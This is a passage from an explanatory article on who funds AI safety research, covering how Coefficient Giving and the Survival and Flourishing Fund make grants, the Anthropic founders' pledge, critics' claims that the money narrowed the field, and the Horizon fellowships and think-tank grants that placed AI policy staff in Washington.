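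It is also hard to say which donors belong in an "effective altruist" total. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, spends most of its AI budget on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable, but it gave $10 million to safety research in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which critics of effective altruism often want to protect from the movement. A total that includes these funders measures support for AI safety, which is broader than effective altruism.

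### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

Coefficient's staff initiate most of its AI grants by finding and approaching promising people and organisations. Coefficient also runs open calls, for example for training programmes and events, and aims to answer applicants within three months. In September 2026 it launched another call, Project Tailwind, for people who want to start AI safety organisations. Initial grants range from $200,000 to $2 million, and groups that are ready to expand can receive from $20 million to $200 million or more.

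Staff then investigate the proposal and judge whether its expected effect on catastrophic risk is large enough to justify the cost. About 43 of Coefficient's 217 employees work on teams that focus on AI. They disagree about many grants and do not decide by majority vote.

If the staff approve a proposal, they recommend the grant to a donor, who pays for it. For most of Open Philanthropy's history that donor was Good Ventures, which almost never refused. Good Ventures has since withdrawn from some areas, and by late 2024 it had told staff that it was not the right funder for certain kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Staff take such proposals to other donors, who turn down many of them.

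Either the staff or the donor can reject an application, and the donor makes the final decision. Private foundations normally work this way, and it isn't sinister. But nobody outside the organisation can overrule a decision, and when a single grantmaker handles 70% of a field's philanthropic money, its refusal matters more than an ordinary foundation's would.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes a grant

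SFF was founded partly on the idea that a rich donor should delegate. Jaan Tallinn supplies the money, and a changing group of part-time "recommenders" advises him on how to spend it.

An applicant first asks for a "speculation grant". Around 40 people each control a budget of $400,000–500,000 for these quick awards, and any of them can approve a grant alone. A speculation grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one.

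In the main round, each recommender estimates how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and software turns those estimates into a proposed division of the budget. Twelve recommenders took part in 2026, two of them anonymously. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has been a recommender three times, wrote that he put in far more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

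The funders make the final decision, but the recommenders' choices reach them through the company that runs the process. In 2026 the company did not forward some applications that the recommenders wanted to fund, and its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash. The company also consulted nine outside organisations about 30–35 disputed proposals. Early messages suggested that this panel could veto grants, but the company later said that the panel's opinions were not binding.

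Three days after its 2026 grant recommendations came out, SFF withdrew one researcher's grant because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

SFF spreads its funding decisions across more people than Coefficient does, but part of its money now comes from the same source. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026 and provided $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. He and Tallinn are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that works in a similar way, with about $45 million in grants expected in its first round. Its evaluators include Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other well-known rationalists. An organisation that Coefficient turns down can therefore apply to several other grantmakers, but more than one of them may rely on Moskovitz's money or some of the same advisers.

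### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Moskovitz and Tuna may not remain the largest donors for long. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, nearly all of which is presumably in the company's shares. In February 2026 Transformer used an estimate from Forbes that each of them owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, which investors then valued at $380 billion:

$380 billion × 1.8% × 80% × 7 founders ≈ $38 billion

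In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, a price that valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to SmartAsset. With that valuation the same sum gives $151 billion, but this is too high. Companies issue new shares as they raise money and pay staff, which dilutes the stakes of existing owners, and the Forbes figure was only an estimate to begin with. The prospectus gives actual holdings, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out founder by founder. After the offering each had between 237 and 241 million shares, or about 1.3% of the company, and together they had 1.673 billion:

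1.673 billion shares × $83 × 80% ≈ $111 billion

KSL puts the pledge at $112 billion, which matches a calculation using the founders' holdings before each sold 3.4 million shares in the offering. The prospectus lists each founder's stake after the sale as 3.2%, but that is a percentage of one class of stock, and applying it to the full $1.5 trillion would more than double the result.

Even the lower figure is a paper value. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 13% on the second. The pledge's value therefore rose by about $19 billion and then fell by about $17 billion, a loss some 30 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. The founders' holdings also include some options and stock units that have yet to become ordinary shares. Their pledge is not contractually binding and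 has no published timetable.

Anthropic's other employees have also made pledges, which the company has agreed to match. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate, and one for each that newer staff donate. TechCrunch estimated that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could be worth $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, where donors give up the money at once but can wait years before recommending a charity.

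The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has committed 5% of its shares, would add about $80 billion. When Anthropic announced the plan in October, it had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out. The first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

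Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports that more than 60 current and former employees have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, but people who sign it support global health and animal welfare as well as work on AI. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children. A philanthropy consultant who spoke to Spear's was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed" to big problems. Still, AI safety receives so little funding that a small share of this money would transform the field. If the founders gave it 1% of their pledge each year, that would be $1.1 billion annually, nearly twice what the field received from all philanthropists in 2025.

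That would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, though perhaps not on the people who advise them. New donors with demanding jobs will want advice, and Coefficient, Longview and Astralis all offer it. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming expansion. He may be right about its share of the money, but other donors could still follow its recommendations for much of their giving.

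### What the AI companies spend

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies whose products it is meant to make safer. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing power at a data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, but a single month's payment is more than twice what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services.

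These contracts overstate the gap in research spending, because Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers. A fairer comparison would use the companies' spending on safety research, which the contracts don't show. The commitments the companies have announced are starting to rival the philanthropists'. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation of AI models. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

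Sacks's account of billionaires funding a campaign against a vulnerable industry is therefore hard to reconcile with the budgets. But most independent researchers have no claim on the companies' money. Many depend on philanthropy, and Coefficient is by far the largest philanthropic funder.

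## Does the funding decide what researchers study?

Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety so that more researchers would work on it, much as donors fund cancer research. Academic critics of effective altruism object specifically that the money spread one worldview through AI research, often among people who never examined it, and that the harm AI already does got less attention as a result.

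### Gebru, Torres and the "TESCREAL bundle"

Timnit Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired in 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. She wrote that the ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI and had started a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She developed the argument with Émile Torres in a 2024 paper for the online journal First Monday. Torres had spent ten years among the people they were criticising and had worked on AI safety.

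Gebru and Torres asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and blamed seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they needed an acronym because figures like Nick Bostrom had ties to so many of these groups that naming each one became unmanageable.

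Gebru was mainly interested in the argument that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism. In the 1990s genetic engineering gave rise to a second wave of eugenicists, who hoped to improve people within a single generation and denied any connection to the first. Gebru and Torres doubt that denial, pointing to the community's preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. They see AGI as the latest attempt to create a superior being.

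They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, they argue, so they want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

The origin of these ideas is weak evidence about what today's researchers believe, because people can hold an idea without sharing the motives of those who first had it. Someone can fear advanced AI without wanting to enhance anybody. The bundle also includes people who bitterly oppose each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. They share some assumptions, including that AI will matter more than almost any other technology, and the acronym is most useful for pointing this out. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these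 views.

Their claim about money is too broad to support conclusions about AI safety. According to Jaiswal, they say that a group of current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Andreessen, has put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has never come close to that, so most of the money must have gone elsewhere, presumably to AI companies.

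### How grants can shape a field without orders

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, looked more closely at how the community works. She had met its members, then a close-knit group on the margins, at academic events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 she and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know what Sam Bankman-Fried's money would do for the community. They looked first at grants from his FTX Future Fund and then at the community's work more broadly. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) covers four parts of that work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

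They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed described its members in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and they had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They often posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and notes its warning that such a community can become a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

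Funding can shape what researchers study without any donor giving orders, because somebody chooses who goes further at several points on the path into the field. The researchers who remain may be entirely free to choose their topics, but most of those who would have chosen differently have already left. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. Along such a path, career advisers recommend some jobs over others. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a post on the movement's own forum, warns that these advisers may send newcomers into AI safety without teaching them the reasoning behind the advice. Fellowship supervisors tend to pick applicants whose work resembles their own, and prize sponsors write the questions. Coefficient Giving's AI staff look for work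 that reduces catastrophic risk, so someone who studies biased hiring software would rarely qualify, however good the work.

The money also reaches people who never joined the movement. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they saw these as ordinary grants and did not ask what ideological project was behind them. She also said on Overthink that the movement's philanthropies had helped create a pool of around $20 million at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. These are better examples of donors' influence than the campus recruits, because a professor who needs time for research will apply to any funder who offers it.

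Effective altruism can't fully explain the field's narrowness. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a paper based on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also finds that AI safety fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity", and that methods struggle to catch on when leading researchers neither use nor value them. Its examples of funding that favoured technical work are grant programmes at OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, so a company and a government made the same choice as the philanthropists.

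### Did the money change anyone's views?

Like-minded people also find each other without a billionaire's funding, as the critics did. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue in which both papers appeared, told Hendrix that they had collected work on power in AI that was struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of it was too negative about the community. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but a small group that agreed on a great deal was checking its own work, roughly as Ahmed and colleagues describe in AI safety.

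*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the links between more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in safety and in ethics mostly work with their own side. It also describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the course of safety research. But the same pattern would appear if donors had only funded people who already agreed with each other, so it is poor evidence that donors divided the field.

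Telling these explanations apart would require comparing people who were alike before some of them were funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's records might allow this. The fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a threshold, which they once set at 2.9. An applicant who scored 2.8 probably differs very little from one who scored 3.0. If applicants just above the threshold kept studying AI catastrophe while those just below it moved to other subjects, the money would be the most likely reason. If both groups kept studying it, the fund had mostly picked people who were already committed. Some rejected applicants would find money elsewhere, which would make the comparison less clear. Surveying fellowship applicants before and after the programme, including those who didn't get in, could show whether the fellows' opinions changed as well as their jobs.

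Neither First Monday paper makes such a comparison. Gebru and Torres drew on leading figures' writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics, and Ahmed and colleagues observed the community as it was.

Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. When FTX then collapsed, the community lost Bankman-Fried, its richest new donor, and still grew. This suggests that conviction mattered more than his money. The test is crude, though, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and ChatGPT, released the same month, alarmed many people who had been sceptical. On present evidence, donors greatly increased the number of people who could make a living studying AI catastrophe, but it is still unclear whether they changed what those people believed.

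### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also complained that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

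Part of this dispute is over what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, work on biased hiring software is AI safety, but they argue that researchers and organisations in the field often talk as though it isn't. A funder that uses "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of catastrophes can truthfully say it supports the field while not funding work on many of the harms the term seems to cover.

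The claim about distraction also combines several claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. One is that talk of extinction produces hype and investment. This raises the questions of whether the talk caused the investment and whether the investment took anything away from work on present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment, because it frightened people and attracted investors at the same time. The paper accepts that discussion of extinction could distract if it were very abstract and openly played down current harms, or if executives used it to argue for regulating themselves.

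The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

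The headlines about extinction worked as one would expect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distract people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
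|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some would look significant by luck. In the only result in the table with a p-value clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what the critics argue. The only result that might support the critics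 is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, but it narrowly misses the threshold, and the larger third study found a small rise instead. Participants in every group of the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

That is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. But the participants read a handful of headlines once, and they could rate one worry higher without rating another lower. A grantmaker with a fixed budget or a legislator with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which don't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

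Ahmed believes the money has gone to the wrong work. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says the view of AGI as essential to solving social problems attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI, though she gives no figures. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that one took money from the other. Without AI safety, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would probably have given more to malaria or farm animals, which they already support, rather than to research on biased algorithms. The critics have a stronger argument about people, because professors have limited time and a talented student who takes a fellowship in AI safety is not available to study anything else.

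### Cremer and Kemp on pressure from colleagues

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp meant *Democratising Risk* (2021) to start a debate about how researchers study existential risk. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it became the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose expecting disagreement. The pair lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. According to Cremer, some colleagues tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticizing the movement's central figures could cost them grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

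Cremer admitted that she and Kemp didn't know whether those fears were justified. She named no one, and her account gives only one side. It does not show that a funder punished anybody. She also thanked the many effective altruists who had judged the paper on its arguments. But scholars who believe criticism is dangerous will keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed it, and the funder may never find out. Some readers told Cremer they agreed with the paper but asked her not to mention their names.

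Will MacAskill replied in the comments that it pained him to hear this, and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Other evidence suggests that critics can keep their funding. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the news site Transformer, which published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths. An established publication can risk offending a funder more easily than a junior researcher whose next contract depends on a grant.

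### Who judges the grants?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made the most detailed attack on the grantmakers' methods in 2025. He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to look up the AI safety staff of five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF) and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A few had worked for ordinary charities, including one who spent a decade in what was probably a fundraising job. The typical grantmaker had done some AI safety research, helped run a small effective altruist organisation and then moved into funding.

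Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 counties in the western United States award money for homelessness services. Applicants knew the scoring system in advance, and everyone could see the final scores. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for supplying as many flats as it had promised. When Open Philanthropy turned down his own group, it sent him a few paragraphs praising the group's policy ideas but doubting its "political aptitudes", without scores or benchmarks. Longview wrote in an email that other opportunities were more promising, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter.

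He had a stake in the matter, since all three had rejected him. But he published the main emails, and they are as vague as he says. Other applicants had similar trouble. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts.

Like Ahmed, Green-Lowe describes funders and researchers who come from the same small world. But Ahmed worries that this community has too much political influence, while Green-Lowe thinks it wastes its money on research and should hire lobbyists. He counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and suspected that grantmakers with research backgrounds felt more comfortable funding people like themselves.

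Green-Lowe proposed a written list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Staff could still overrule the total if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund had formal criteria, but he gave examples from several foundations that showed this was false. Another grantmaker made the better objection that if advocacy groups earned points for meetings with Congress, they would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could score the quality of the meetings too.

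He argues that AI grantmakers can't learn from experience, because nobody can observe whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. If he is right, nobody knows which criteria deserve points either, which is a harder problem for a scoring system. Scoring is easier for homeless shelters, where funders can count beds. A scoring system for AI governance would not necessarily produce better grants, but it would let applicants see the funder's reasons and dispute them, which they mostly can't do now.

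### Political caution

Some insiders complain that fear of controversy narrows the field more than ideology does. A commenter on LessWrong claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center" because Moskovitz, a prominent Democratic donor, did not want to be associated with it. If so, any organisation hoping for a grant would have a reason to avoid conservatives.

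Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, replied that this was an exaggeration. He said Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of conservative advocacy, with fuzzy boundaries, and still funded groups that regularly worked with Republicans. His team had searched for good conservative projects for years and recommended those it found to other donors. Those donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but he said there weren't enough projects worth funding.

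His critics reasonably replied that if conservatives hear that the largest donor is closed to them, few will start an organisation and apply, so the donor may be partly responsible for the shortage Muehlhauser described. One critic estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and expected this to continue. Muehlhauser denied this, and he turned out to be right about the forecast, since other donors provided about a fifth of the money in 2025.

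Muehlhauser also denied that his employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted grantees to be polite about AI companies or about itself. He said it was happy to work with its critics, and he posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised the leading AI companies. The list wrongly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. He has written that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power, and that people who believe this should argue for it loudly. But he thinks most practical progress has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. A funder who thinks so will support quiet experts over campaigners even if it does not fear controversy.

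### Which reforms did anyone adopt?

Cremer's post proposed breaking up the big funding bodies, relying less on technology billionaires, protecting whistle-blowers, paying for criticism, opening up funding decisions and giving ordinary members more say in them. The movement took up the easiest of these. MacAskill made his offer, and in 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a contest with prizes for criticism of the movement.

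Nobody broke up the largest funder, although Coefficient now raises some of its money from other donors.

Green-Lowe found that funders only partly explained how they judged grants. Open Philanthropy had published the main considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said that it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application without saying what earned points. SFF passed on anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of questions. One recommender told Green-Lowe that they were "not a DC insider" and had mostly deferred to people who were.

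Academics have also made proposals. *Studying People to Study AI* asks funders to budget for expensive research on human beings, which would change the mix of projects more directly than any scoring system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws in their work. Outsiders could then check the claims of a close-knit community without joining it, but such a code has little force unless funders or journals insist on it.

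The Anthropic founders' pledge could give the field the wider mix of funders that Cremer wanted. But it would also make the field more dependent on donors who got rich from technology, and this time their money would have come from AI.

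## Has the money bought influence in government?

Donors' money has helped people who fear an AI catastrophe get jobs close to power in Washington. But most of the federal policies that critics attribute to them failed or did not last.

In late 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico did much of the reporting behind the charge. His October article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, showed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022.

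### The Horizon fellowships

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted the government to license AI companies, also had one, who came straight from OpenAI. Bordelon found other current and former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

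The programme began under Open Philanthropy's own name. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and told them that fellows in Congress would do work such as drafting legislation and educating members. The first 15 fellows cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 each, including training and other expenses. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, two went to Congress, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and similar organisations.

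Horizon then became a separate organisation with more donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of that. Nearly half came through two charities that pass on other people's money, so the public can't tell who supplied it.

Fellows train for about ten weeks and then look for a host organisation willing to take them. Most earn a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A fellowship lasts a year or two, but it can lead to a much longer career. An early assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that everyone who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

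Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advertisement, which promised applicants introductions to hiring managers. But consultants who later launched Horizon ran the programme, so Open Philanthropy's permanent staff may have had little to do with it. One of the consultants, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies.

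Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Bordelon found an August 2022 document that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it said they need not hold any particular worldview. Such an invitation will attract many people who already worry about catastrophes, even if nobody asks them what they believe.

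### How a nonprofit can pay someone who works in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency temporarily borrow someone with scarce skills from a university or nonprofit. The person usually stays on the employer's payroll, and the agency can choose whether to reimburse the employer. Bordelon wrote that the act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, but it mainly concerns federal agencies, and the House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows paid by outsiders.

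The arrangement may be legal and still create a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

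Horizon's defenders rightly reply that other groups do the same thing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for 50 years and had more than 270 there in 2023. That autumn it added six AI fellows, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35% of the cost, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). A former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI had proposed the scheme. One of the six fellows went to Heinrich and another to Rounds, so each senator had one fellow supported by Open Philanthropy and one whose salary came partly from AI companies. Horizon also gave the AAAS scheme $150,000.

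Stretton also objected to the AAAS scheme, comparing it to big banks paying staff on the Banking Committee. Congress has made itself dependent on such programmes. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its offices can't afford many permanent experts. TechCongress, a fellowship founded by a former congressional aide, shows that such programmes can be run differently. It stopped taking corporate money and avoids applicants who want to work only on AI.

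### What the fellows worked on

Most of the offices Bordelon contacted played down their fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator made the decisions and his fellow worked under senior aides. Young's fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had mostly worked on policy related to the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping to write the licensing plan.

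Two years later the conservative Washington Examiner looked for evidence of what fellows had achieved. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The Examiner's article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy. It focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own website described one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as "supporting export controls", and another fellow had studied the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

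The article's most prominent example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. While he was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters criticising Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and the Washington Examiner found no evidence that the fellow had. Horizon replied that its fellows span the political spectrum and that their hosts decide what they do. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows doubted both export controls and effective altruism.

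### Grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on fellows. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. These grants made up almost all of CSET's funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He had been CSET's founding director and then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. The Center for a New American Security also received several grants, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI.

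CSET and RAND both said that funders had no say in their findings. Bordelon did not claim that funders dictated anything, and he told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy often set few conditions beyond the area it wanted people to study. But he thought so much money was hard to refuse, and that it discouraged people who doubted the focus on extinction from saying so on the record. Bordelon also obtained a recording of an internal meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about the think tank's AI work.

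In Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic threats to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats had begun long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Most of the other researchers who complained to Bordelon were anonymous because they feared losing money. But Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist, publicly called the philosophical quarrel over AI a distraction. He told VentureBeat that RAND was "not set up" to let anyone push an ideological agenda.

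### What became of the policies

People who work in a senator's office have a chance to make their case, but lawmakers may not accept it. At a film screening in November 2023, a researcher from the Future of Life Institute urged Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Lieu did not commit himself. Minutes later, he told Bordelon that he was unsure AI posed such extreme dangers and wondered why so few people asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

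To prove influence, critics would have to show that some policy would have been different without the money. The policies they have cited most often are licensing, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the chip controls.

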